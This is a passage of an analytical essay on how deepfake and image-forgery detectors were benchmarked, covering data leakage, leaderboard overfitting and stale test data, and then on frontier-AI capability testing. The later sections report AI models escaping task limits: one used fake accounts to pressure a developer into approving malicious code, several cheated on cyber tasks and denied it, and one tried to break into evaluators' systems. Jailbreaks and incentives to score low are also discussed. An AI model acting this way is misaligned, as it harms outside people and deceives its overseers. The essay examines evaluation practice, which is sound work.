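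Research outside the programme suggests that overfitting is a serious possibility. *Analysing Statistical methods for Automatic Detection of Image Forgery* (2021) argues that published accuracies of nearly 100% may depend heavily on the choice of data set. In a review of the field, *On the Effectiveness of Image Manipulation Detection*, VidalMata, Saboia and colleagues (2023) write that most learned detectors work well on the kind of forgery they trained on and poorly on others. *Towards Benchmarking and Evaluating Deepfake Detection* (2022) compared 11 fake-video detectors and found that all of them did much worse on data sets they had not trained on. The best averaged an AUC of only about 0.61.

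None of this proves that MediFor's detectors had the same weakness. When a detector fails on another data set, the forgers, cameras, compression and forgery methods have usually all changed, so nobody can tell how much of the failure comes from the detector having learned the original forgers' habits. A cleaner test would give the same photographs and instructions to forgers who had never worked for the programme.

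### The reuse of the 2016 images

Outside researchers kept using NIST's 2016 practice images for years after the programme had moved on. They wanted a standard way to compare detectors that locate edits, but NIST had not divided the manipulated images into training and test sets, so researchers made their own splits. *Hybrid LSTM and Encoder-Decoder Architecture for Detection of Image Forgeries* (2019) used 70% of its images for training, 5% for validation and 25% for testing. *SPAN* (2020) reused a split from an earlier paper, with 404 images for training and 160 for testing.

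Many of the images are almost the same. In *IMDL-BenCo*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared every pair of the 564 manipulated images with a standard measure of visual similarity. They grouped images that scored above 0.9 out of 1, sorted each group by hand according to the type of edit, and kept one image of each type, which left 183. In their example, the images and their altered regions look the same, so a detector trained on one image can mark the right region in another from memory.

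A random split does little to keep near-duplicates of training images out of the test set. Ma and colleagues kept about one in three images. If the images had all come in groups of three near-duplicates, a random split into 404 training and 160 test images would leave about 92% of the test images with at least one near-duplicate in the training set. The real groups varied in size, so the true share could be quite different, but it was probably large.

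For comparison, *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) puts the overlap between the training and test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at under 2%. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) reports that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100, two other standard collections, have duplicates in the training data. Replacing the duplicates with new images lowered performance by 9% to 14% in relative terms. This most likely refers to a rise in errors, since replacing 3.3% of a test can't lower accuracy by more than 3.3 percentage points. The distortion could be far greater if most test images have near-duplicates in the training data, as may have been true of the 2016 set.

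How much did it distort the scores? Ma and colleagues used F1, which measures the overlap between the pixels a system marks and the pixels that someone really altered:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

The detector PSCC-Net had a published F1 score of 0.742 (a perfect map scores 1) on the 2016 images after further training on part of them. When Ma and colleagues trained it only on other data, it scored 0.214 or 0.369, depending on the data. Another detector, ObjectFormer, had a published score of 0.826 but scored 0.173 or 0.268 without training on the 2016 images.

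We can't attribute the whole gap to the near copies. A detector normally improves when it trains on images like those in the test, even if none are near copies. The high scores also came from the detectors' original papers, while the low ones came from Ma and colleagues' own versions, including an ObjectFormer they rebuilt from its written description. They also complain that papers in this field use several formulas under the name F1, some of which give much higher scores.

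Their cleaned set of 183 images doesn't settle the question either. Eight detectors scored roughly the same on it as on the full set, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that they had removed the problem. But none of the detectors was trained on the 2016 images in that experiment, so none could have memorized near copies of the test images. An informative experiment would train the same detector twice, once on a random split and once on a split that keeps near copies on the same side. Ma and colleagues recommend the second kind of split but don't report any scores from it.

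A result in *TrainFors* (Nandi, Natarajan and Abd-Almageed, 2023) suggests that near copies did not make the 2016 test easy. Nandi and colleagues trained four detectors on a new collection of images, then trained them further on part of each test collection. The further training raised PSCC-Net's F1 on the 2016 images from 0.293 to 0.387, a gain of 0.094. Its gains on the four other collections were between 0.083 and 0.112. If near copies had helped, the gain on the 2016 images should have been much larger than the others. Nandi and colleagues count 611 images in the 2016 set rather than 564, so they may have used a different version or split. They do warn more generally that training and testing on the same collection may bias the results.

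The overlap is well established, but its effect on scores has not been measured. In November 2026, researchers were still handling it in different ways. *A Unified Framework for Image Manipulation Localization Under Multi-Type Weak Supervision* (2026) tests on the cleaned set, while *OCBI* (2026) uses 240 of the original entries and keeps the duplicates. Because *OCBI* trains its detector on another collection, the duplicates give some scenes extra weight in the score but don't expose the detector to test images during training.

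The version of the 2016 set that researchers used also has no genuine images, so it can't reveal false alarms. VidalMata and colleagues point out that researchers often test detectors only on altered images, and that many detectors mark parts of untouched photographs as fake.

### Facebook's deepfake contest

Facebook, now Meta, ran a much larger contest than any of NIST's, and its results are the best-known example of forensic software failing on secret data. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the company hired more than 3,500 actors, made deepfakes from their videos, and gave entrants about 115,000 clips for training. The contest opened in December 2019 with $1 million in prizes. Its 2,114 participants had submitted 35,109 models, about 17 each, by the end of March 2020.

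During the contest, a public leaderboard ranked entrants on one set of test videos. The organisers then ran the submitted code on 10,000 videos that no entrant had seen. Meta reports that the best model on the public set was 82.56% accurate, while the best on this secret set was 65.18% accurate. The 17-point difference does not measure how far any one detector's accuracy fell, because these were different models. The winner had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard.

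The percentages are probably not accuracy in the usual sense either. The contest ranked entrants by log loss. To calculate it, one takes the probability that a detector gave to the right answer for each video, and averages the negative logarithms:

log loss = −average of ln(probability given to the right answer)

Lower log loss is better, and a detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.693. The winner's log loss was 0.42798, and e raised to the power −0.42798 is 0.6518. That matches the 65.18% Meta reported, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Meta seems to have converted the log loss into a percentage and called it accuracy.

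Suppose a detector is right on 85% of videos and always gives its answer a probability of 85%. Its log loss is 0.423, which the same conversion turns into 65.5%. If both figures were 95%, the result would be 82%. The winner may therefore have judged far more than 65% of the secret videos correctly. The secret test was still clearly harder, but the popular reading that the best detector in the world was only a little better than a coin toss is probably wrong.

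Log loss also penalizes misplaced confidence. A detector that gives the right answer a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the total for that video, more than ten times the winner's average. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) reports that about 60% of submissions had a log loss of 0.69 or lower on the secret set. A program that always answers "50%" would score 0.69, so roughly 40% of submissions did worse than that. Many of them may have been overconfident rather than wrong about most videos.

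Some of the fall must come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is later tested on. The public set contained only videos made for the contest, with people who did not appear in the training clips. The secret set added videos from the internet. The organisers also included paintings and makeup tutorials to confuse the detectors, and disguised some videos in ways they had not used in the public set.

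*DFGC 2021* (2021), a paper on a later contest, reports results for the top two models from Facebook's contest. They did well on test videos made in the same way as the training clips and on another research collection, but badly on videos from the internet. This suggests that overfitting to particular videos was not the main problem, because models that had mainly memorised their training clips should also have done badly on new clips of the same kind.

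The changes in rank are weaker evidence of overfitting than they look. The next four winners had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard, which Meta takes to show how important it is to cope with unfamiliar examples. But 37th out of 2,114 is still in the top 2%, and first and tenth place on the secret set were only 0.024 apart in log loss, so small differences between the two sets of videos could easily reorder the top ten.

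### How much harm does a leaderboard do?

In principle, a team can work out most of a test's answer key from leaderboard scores alone. Suppose a test has 100 photographs, half of them fake, and a team submits 200 sets of random guesses. Some sets will score below 50 by chance. The team reverses every answer in those sets, then takes a majority vote of all 200 sets on each photograph. The combined answers will get about 87 out of 100 right without anyone looking at the photographs. On new photographs, the team would do no better than chance.

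*The Ladder* (2015) explains why the usual formulas for the error in a test score don't account for overfitting to a leaderboard. They assume that someone chose the system before seeing any results, but entrants can base each submission on the scores of earlier ones. Kaggle, which hosted Facebook's contest, gives feedback on one part of the test data and decides the final ranking on another. This protects the final ranking, but the scores shown during the contest can still be inflated.

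*The Ladder* proposes rounding scores and showing a team a new one only when it clearly beats the team's previous best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that a determined participant could still extract information from these scores. It suggests that organisers instead report an estimate from a random resample of the test data.

Most participants seem to use their submissions to try out ideas rather than to extract answers. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of 15 years of Kaggle contests, finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though both vary a lot and some contests had large gaps between them. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* reports that models with good public scores also tended to have good private scores in Facebook's contest.

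The correlation between public and private scores is evidence against the worst case, in which teams climb the leaderboard while their detectors get no better. Public scores could still all be a few points too high, because uniform inflation wouldn't affect the correlation. Together with the failures on internet videos, the correlation suggests that unfamiliar data was a bigger problem than leaderboard tuning. If so, limiting the number of submissions would address only the smaller problem.

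MediFor's teams had many chances to tune their systems. Fiscus and colleagues report that teams could use an automatic scoring server with 65 data sets, and that by April 2020 it had received more than 2,596 submissions and completed 12,142 scoring runs. Some entries were probably variants of one design. For example, the names of two Mayachitra detectors in the 2020 test both begin with "trainmodel9b". Trying variants is normal engineering when the scores come from development data. It inflates the results only when the same data is later used to rank the systems. NIST did not break down the 12,142 runs by data set, so it is unclear how many used such data.

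## Did the test data keep up with new ways of faking media?

If unfamiliar fakes caused more trouble in Facebook's contest than tuning to the leaderboard did, an evaluator needs test data that changes as fast as the forgers' tools. NIST added new kinds of fakes every year while DARPA funded MediFor, but added very little after that.

### What each year added

| Year | New in NIST's tests |
|---|---|
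| 2016 | Fakes with a single edit |
| 2017 | Fakes with several edits in a row |
| 2018 | Separate sets of 1,340 images and 118 videos for fakes made with generative networks |
| 2019 | More than 80 kinds of edit in the main image set |
| 2020 | More work on compression and on the processing that social media sites apply to uploads |
| 2022 | 2,000 images for detecting splices and 480 for detecting hidden messages |

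The generative networks of 2018 were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make pictures by competing against a second that tries to tell them from real ones. NIST reacted quickly to deepfakes. *OpenMFC 2022 Evaluation Program* (Guan, Chocot and colleagues, 2022) dates them from late 2017, and NIST's next round included a test for them.

The video test was small, though, with 58 deepfakes, 40 videos altered with a GAN in other ways, and 20 apparently genuine videos. One false alarm among the 20 genuine videos is a rate of 5%, so NIST's usual measure, the detection rate at 5% false alarms, would have depended on a single video. NIST also counted ordinary edits as fakes in these tests, so a detector that caught every GAN fake but no ordinary edits would have lost points.

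The main image set stayed closer to traditional forgery. Of the 5,750 manipulated images in the 2019 set, 530 involved a GAN, and NIST labelled only 22 as face manipulations, although Guan and colleagues call impersonation a major threat from deepfakes. But about 88% of the manipulated images included some technique for hiding the traces of editing, which made the set more demanding.

After MediFor ended, OpenMFC used the same GAN sets, with 1,340 images and 118 videos, as its deepfake tests. In December 2022 the best public AUC on the images was still 0.69, as in the first round. By then forgers had diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Guan, Ghorbanian and colleagues date these models from 2021 in *NIST Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC)*. Yet their slides, from January 2025, still list the 2018 data for both deepfake tasks and describe the replacements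 as "coming". They name face-swapping programs and GANs as the tools for making the replacements, so even the new sets might not have included fakes made with diffusion models.

A score of 0.69 means that the 2018 images were still difficult, but they had become less relevant. A detector could have scored 1.0 on them and still missed every picture from a diffusion model, and a newsroom could not have learned this from the score.

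### SemaFor's attempt to look ahead

SemaFor's designers tried to get new kinds of fakes into the tests before forgers used them widely. DARPA paid five groups to study the threat and set challenges for the detector teams. According to DARPA, NVIDIA was to supply generation algorithms and advise on what faster hardware would make possible. Google was to describe disinformation threats to large internet platforms, and New York University was to follow changes in the media through its links with a city-wide media lab. With an evaluation every eight months, a new generator could have entered the tests within a year of its invention.

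There is little public evidence on how well this worked. SemaFor's founding assumption, that generators make mistakes of meaning, did not last. By 2026, Trapeznikov and colleagues wrote in their account of the SAFE video challenge that new generators increasingly defeat checks for such mistakes. Several of these researchers work for companies that held SemaFor contracts, so they had no obvious reason to play down the idea.

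The programme did not rely on that assumption alone. Its systems did well on wholly AI-generated images but less well on video from newer generators. The published summaries don't show whether the challenge setters' warnings helped with the images or came too late for the video.

The SAFE audio challenge allows a rough comparison between SemaFor's detectors and those of outside teams. Trapeznikov and colleagues set the difficulty of its first task so that two SemaFor detectors each had a balanced accuracy of 0.83. The top five entrants scored 0.87, 0.77, 0.74, 0.68 and 0.67, so only one beat the SemaFor detectors. This suggests that SemaFor's audio work was still competitive in 2025, although the comparison favours SemaFor because the organisers knew its detectors' scores when they chose the test data, while the entrants never heard any of that data.

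DARPA's last attempt to keep up was AI FORCE, for which it planned to publish a new task every four weeks. It had announced a March 2024 start, but its schedule has the first task opening on 6 May and the second on 3 June, with two more to follow in July and August. A four-week cycle gets new generators into a test quickly, but it also favours teams that already have a detector to adapt, because four weeks is hardly enough to build one.

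In the third task, every video was an AI-generated talking head, and entrants had to work out whether the person shown or someone else was controlling it. People now use such avatars legitimately in training videos and online meetings, so a detector that flags all synthetic video could not tell impostors from legitimate users. An evaluator that only replaced old images with new ones would have missed this change from the usual task of deciding whether a video is real. DARPA's challenge page gives no results for any of the four tasks, so it is unclear whether the fast cycle led to better detectors.

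### Fakes collected from the internet

MediFor's data makers could include only the kinds of fakes they had thought of. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses media that people had come across and suspected was fake. Most of it came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free non-profit site where journalists, and later the public, could have suspicious items checked. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

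Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source detectors for each medium and compared the results with the same detectors' scores on the data sets used in the detectors' original papers. They then trained the detectors further on 60% of the new collection and tested them on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial detectors, whose makers had not seen the data.

| Medium | Average AUC on the original data | Average AUC on the new collection | Best AUC after further training | AUC of the top commercial detector |
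|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report average drops in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The video figure looks like a mistake, since their individual scores give a drop of about 41%. The percentages also understate how badly the detectors did, because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector whose AUC falls by 48%, from 1.0 to 0.52, has lost almost all its ability to tell real media from fake.

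The collection is harder to classify than ordinary internet traffic. People often uploaded an item because they couldn't tell whether it was real, so obvious fakes and unremarkable holiday videos are both rare. The collection is therefore a good test for a fact-checker's tool, but results on it don't reliably predict how a detector would do on everything posted to a website.

Nobody kept a journal of these fakes, so seven people labelled them by tracing sources and looking for signs of AI. They left out items they couldn't settle. Their leader rechecked a tenth of the data and disagreed with 6.6% of the video labels, 7.9% of the audio labels and 9% of the image labels, mostly over whether an item was clear enough to label at all. When the sources didn't settle whether a recording was fake, the team called it fake only if it had audible flaws and at least two commercial detectors flagged it.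 Commercial audio detectors were therefore tested partly against labels that commercial detectors had helped decide, which may help explain their score of 0.93.

The gains from further training may be overstated, because Chandra and colleagues kept items that differed only slightly, such as two crops of the same video. If one crop was in the training data and the other in the test, a detector could have recognised the second from memory, as with the near copies in NIST's 2016 set.

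New generators explain part of the failure. Two of the video detectors were about 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models than on the others, and the gap shrank to about 5% after further training. But many of the other weaknesses had little to do with new technology, and an evaluator could have tested for them in 2018. Accuracy fell by 31% on videos where only some of the faces were fake. Even after further training, the audio detectors were 18% less accurate on clips with background music, and the image detectors were 9% less accurate on pictures with text over them.

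*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 review of the field, compares how detectors perform on different kinds of unfamiliar data. One image detector, AIDE, was 90.8% accurate on pictures from generators it had not trained on, but only 67.0% accurate on unfamiliar subject matter. Another, CoDA, fell from 91.0% to 77.7%. For these detectors, an evaluator that updated the generators every month but kept the same kinds of scene would have missed the larger weakness.

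Copying a picture, for example by photographing it on a screen, can reduce detectors' accuracy even more. In one test, a detector that works by reconstructing the picture classified 79.4% of all images correctly but caught only 1.4% of the fakes that had been copied this way. GramNet, an older detector that examines texture, caught 79.5% of the same fakes.

### Much better results in 2026

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which detectors did far better. The organisers used 42 generators released between 2022 and 2026. They gave teams training images from 20 open-source generators and kept the commercial generators and most of the strongest open-source ones for later stages. They left half the test images clean and applied one to five distortions to each of the others. The contest used 36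 types of distortion in all, including blur, compression and attacks designed to erase watermarks.

The winner had an AUC of 0.997 on clean images and 0.972 on distorted ones. Its scores on the hidden test set were almost the same as on the open one. The ninth-placed team had an AUC of 0.995 on clean images but only 0.834 on distorted ones. If the organisers had used only clean images, they could have concluded that both teams had practically solved the problem.

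These scores show that well-prepared detectors can cope with recent image generators. However, the generators that the organisers held back weren't necessarily new to the teams. The winners gathered millions of extra training images, some from commercial generators in the same families as those in the test, such as Google's Nano Banana. The third-placed team looked at the validation images and added three distortions to its training to match them. A company defending a website would sensibly do both, but a forger might use a generator or distortion that the company hadn't prepared for.

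The test also covered a narrow range of fakes. The organisers generated all of them themselves, entirely from text, so the test did not include photographs with something pasted in, which were among SemaFor's weak points. Gushchin and colleagues don't report how the winners did on fakes that someone had posted to deceive people. The difference between their 0.972 and the 0.54 from Deepfake-Eval-2024 doesn't show that detectors nearly doubled in quality in two years, because the fakes, the labels and the detectors' training data all differed.

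The SAFE video challenge gives some idea of how much a detector depends on having seen the latest generators. Trapeznikov and colleagues tested entries on 13 of them. The winning team trained on output from four open-source video generators, none of which were in the test, and achieved an AUC of 0.93. Another team reached 0.88 after training on the output of a single generator. An older detector, which the organisers entered for comparison, scored 0.74. It was also trained on generators outside the test, so the winners' advantage probably came largely from better design. For example, they started from a large general-purpose vision model and made extra training fakes by passing real videos through part of a generator.

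A generator's age is also a poor guide to how hard its videos are to detect. The top teams averaged an AUC of 0.98 on videos from Runway's Gen-4 Turbo but only 0.77 on those from Seedance 1 Pro, though both are modern commercial systems. Evaluators can't assume that last year's results on one generator will hold for its rivals, so they have to include many generators in the test data.

Ordinary processing again caused more trouble. The best AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.82 after the organisers resized, compressed, blurred or otherwise processed the videos, although most of the changes were barely visible. When the organisers filmed the videos off a screen, the leading teams averaged an AUC of 0.62. Even on unprocessed videos, none of the detectors worked at the false alarm rates below 1% that a large website would need. In the audio challenge, the leading team's detection rate fell from 79% on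 untouched fakes to 39% after the organisers added car noise, added echo, re-recorded the fakes through a loudspeaker, or did all three.

### Ways of keeping a test current

Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights organisation WITNESS are trying to slow this ageing with a benchmark designed for frequent updates. In *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) argue that a few samples from many generators are more useful than millions from a few generators. The first release, in July 2025, had 250 images from each of 43 image generators, 250 original clips from each of 40 audio generators, and only ten videos from each of 27 video generators and deepfake tools.

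Small samples have two practical benefits. The organisers can add a new generator soon after its release, because someone can make ten videos by hand even on a website that offers no automated access. Ten videos are also too few to be much use for training a detector.

But ten videos are too few to measure precisely how well a detector works on any one generator. If a detector catches eight of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 44% and 97%. Roca and colleagues point out that the videos contain more than 30,000 frames, but frames from the same video are so similar that they add much less information than that number suggests. With 250 images and the same 80% success rate, the range narrows to about 75% to 85%. The benchmark is therefore much better for finding a detector's weaknesses on particular image generators than on particular video generators.

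The collection also includes real cases that journalists and human rights workers sent to WITNESS for analysis. Experts labelled these "likely" manipulated, "likely" authentic or inconclusive. Those labels are less certain than NIST's journals, but a forced yes or no on a blurry clip would hide the experts' doubt. Everything else in the collection is AI-generated, so anyone who wants to measure false alarms on a larger scale has to supply more genuine media.

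Roca and colleagues forbid training on the benchmark data but admit that they can't prevent it, since the data is public. They therefore advise organisations that want to buy a detector not to choose one by its benchmark score. Buyers need a test that the seller has never seen, though developers can still use the public data to find faults in their own detectors.

NIST has tried another approach in its GenAI evaluations, which began in 2024. Some teams enter generators, and others enter detectors that try to recognise the output. This keeps the test material up to date as long as good generator teams keep entering, and NIST doesn't have to guess what forgers will do next. Guan and colleagues list red-team versus blue-team contests like this among NIST's responses to changing technology.

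But the difficulty of such a test depends on which generator teams enter. If detectors catch 80% of the fakes one year and 70% the next, the detectors may have got worse, or the generator teams may have got better. NIST could tell which by reusing some of the first year's generators in the second test. Generator teams may also have different aims from fraudsters, since a team that wants to win will try to fool the detectors in that round, while a fraudster may only need to fool a hurried bank clerk over a bad phone line.

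### After the funding ended

Without a sponsor, OpenMFC did not keep up the yearly supply of new forgeries, for which MediFor had paid professional manipulators. NIST did keep the website, scoring software and old data available for years, which cost relatively little. Guan and colleagues list time, labour, cost, privacy and consent among the main obstacles to new data. Meanwhile, by their count, the number of preprints mentioning GANs, deepfakes or generative AI rose from 34 in 2016 to 2,276 in 2024.

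According to NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, its researchers are developing a Forensics Deepfake Evaluation programme. The US government's AI Action Plan recommends that NIST consider turning it into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark. The work could be more stable under a guideline than under a research programme with an end date, but it would still need money for new fakes.

SemaFor's testing work has survived better, because DSRI, the non-profit institute that took over AI FORCE, paid for new challenges with new data. Systems & Technology Research, one of the five groups that DARPA had paid to anticipate threats, helped organise both SAFE challenges. The company had devised fakes for SemaFor's closed programme, and in effect it now does so for challenges that anyone can enter. Jia and colleagues also mention a SAFE image challenge in which systems must locate the synthetic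 part of partly synthetic pictures. If it belongs to the same series, it addresses a gap left by the NTIRE contest.

DSRI's commitment is looser than DARPA's was. SemaFor's contractors had to take part in regular evaluations, but DARPA announced no schedule or budget for the challenges DSRI would run.

The detectors have fared worst. DARPA released many of SemaFor's tools for others to use, but its *About Analytic Catalog* was last updated in March 2024, six months before the programme ended. One image detector in the catalog was trained only on images from GANs that predate diffusion models. The splice detector dates from MediFor and uses settings learned by December 2020. A few tools can stay useful for longer, such as a text detector that can adapt to a new generator without labelled examples, though the newest generator on its list is GPT-3.5. The government may have newer versions, but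 a newsroom has to retrain and retest the public ones before relying on them.

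## How does testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities differ?

A forensic detector has one task, so an evaluator can keep the test current by adding new fakes. A general AI model can write software, explain a laboratory procedure or imitate a bank's customer service, and its developer did not build it for the harmful uses that concern an evaluator. The evaluator has to choose which harms to test for, design tasks that approximate them, and decide how much ability is too much.

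### Who tests, and with what access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A government factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025), lists the main subjects of this work as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. By October it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)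 relays a report that the government planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

Under the May agreements, developers may provide models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters block others. If these protections stay on during a test, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the protections stopped it from answering. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running cyber evaluations without the release safeguards as standard practice.

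CAISI has also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models that anyone can download. An evaluator needs no agreement to test these models and can run them on its own machines, as Data Machines did with MediFor's containers. For most leading models, the evaluator has to send its questions to the developer's computers.

METR's access has varied over time. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which had a four-week assessment window, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argues that regularly assessing a whole company is much more promising than testing one model at release, at least for finding out whether models pursue aims their developers did not intend.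 Companies use their models internally before releasing them, so a test at release can come too late.

A developer can also decline a test, which SemaFor's performers could not do. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests at the time, which may have been part of the reason. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

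### Questions, agent tasks and expert exercises

The cheapest test is a set of questions, like the 30 that Deloitte's team asked Amazon's model. But knowing how a procedure works doesn't guarantee that a person can carry it out, or that a model can when it has to use tools over many steps.

Evaluators therefore also set agent tasks, in which a model gets tools and a goal and works without step-by-step help. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such challenge that AISI ran 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. Evaluators repeat a task because a model can take a different route each time. But 43 runs of one challenge give little information about other challenges, just as 60 versions of one forgery in MediFor gave little information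 about other forgeries.

AISI had given the model internet access, to match what a real attacker would have. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most testing about two months later, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI has to choose between a realistic test and a safe one, because a model cut off from the internet may do worse than it would in an attacker's hands. NIST never faced that choice, because a forensic detector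 could not have hurt anyone during a test.

Agent tasks are also hard to score. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. Most denied it when asked. AISI used an automated monitor to find the cheating and treats its counts as minimums, because the monitor may have missed some. In one case, AISI had accidentally set up an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A model that obtains the flag by a shortcut has not shown the skill that the task was meant to measure, much as a detector that recognises a quality setting has not learned to spot forgery. But breaking into the evaluator's computers is itself a dangerous capability, so an evaluator that discards such runs would lose useful evidence.

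METR combines a model's results on many agent tasks into a time horizon, which is roughly the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. *METR Time Horizons* describes a 2026 update that added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR's older estimate was that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, and growth was faster in the update. At that speed, a set of tasks can become too easy within a year or two. OpenMFC's old deepfakes lost their value in a similar way, but there it was because forgers had improved.

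For biology, Anthropic asked people with relevant expertise to use Mythos 5.2 on difficult projects. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another 16 on one about rare earths. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

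### A trial with beginners

Unlike participants' opinions, a randomised trial can establish what participants would have achieved without the model, because it includes a group that works without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) had 153 novices attempt a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

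This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, regardless of the models' scores on written questions. It is weaker evidence that the models did not help at all, because only four or five people in each group finished, and a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

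A trial like this takes months to run and write up, so its results describe models that developers have already replaced. Question sets and agent tasks can produce results before release, but someone has to guess what those results mean for what a person could do in a laboratory. A sensible evaluator would use occasional trials to check how well the faster tests predict what people can do. CAISI is working on guidance for such studies of "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a first draft.

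### One evaluation from start to finish

METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 for Anthropic in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement. METR assessed how well the model could do AI research and development, because a model that automated this work could speed up AI progress beyond what people can supervise.

METR (2026) tested an early version of the model over the internet, while the model ran on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic also answered a questionnaire and took part in a researcher interview. One task was the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. It is named after a public contest in which entrants try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, so a program can check the result.

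By 23 September, METR had concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain. The evidence for the improvement came partly from METR's own test and partly from what Anthropic told it. In MediFor, NIST scored the detectors' outputs itself, so it did not have to rely on a team's account of how good its detector was.

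METR then drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, nearly seven weeks after METR's observations. Developers can keep training a model during such a gap, so an early version may differ from the one customers get.

Meanwhile, METR had finished a separate assessment with much more inside information. According to Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews these documents, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but Mowshowitz disagreed.

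Anthropic released the model in two forms, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cyber security. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, for organisations that apply for access. METR's test did not cover the risks these safeguards address. Anthropic made several judgements, and METR supplied evidence for one of them.

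### When the builder may want a low score

Unlike a forensics team, a developer may prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability test, because a high one can mean delay, expensive safeguards or fewer customers. The same developer wants a high score on a safeguard test, which measures how well a model's protections resist misuse, and has reason to publicise one. AISI's testers timed how long they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, describes this as about a 40-fold improvement.

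Developers don't always prefer low capability scores. Companies buy models that are good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models describes them as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any the company had released. An evaluator therefore has to find out what the developer stands to gain or lose from each test, because adding a few points to every score won't correct for the developer's bias.

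The reversal also changes the effect of a leak. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 biology questions, half of which have leaked, and treats 60 correct answers as the threshold for dangerous capability.

Model A can answer 40% of such questions, but it has memorised the 50 leaked ones, which happened to be in its training data with their answers. It gets all 50 of those right and 20 of the other 50, so it scores 70 out of 100 and the evaluator raises a false alarm.

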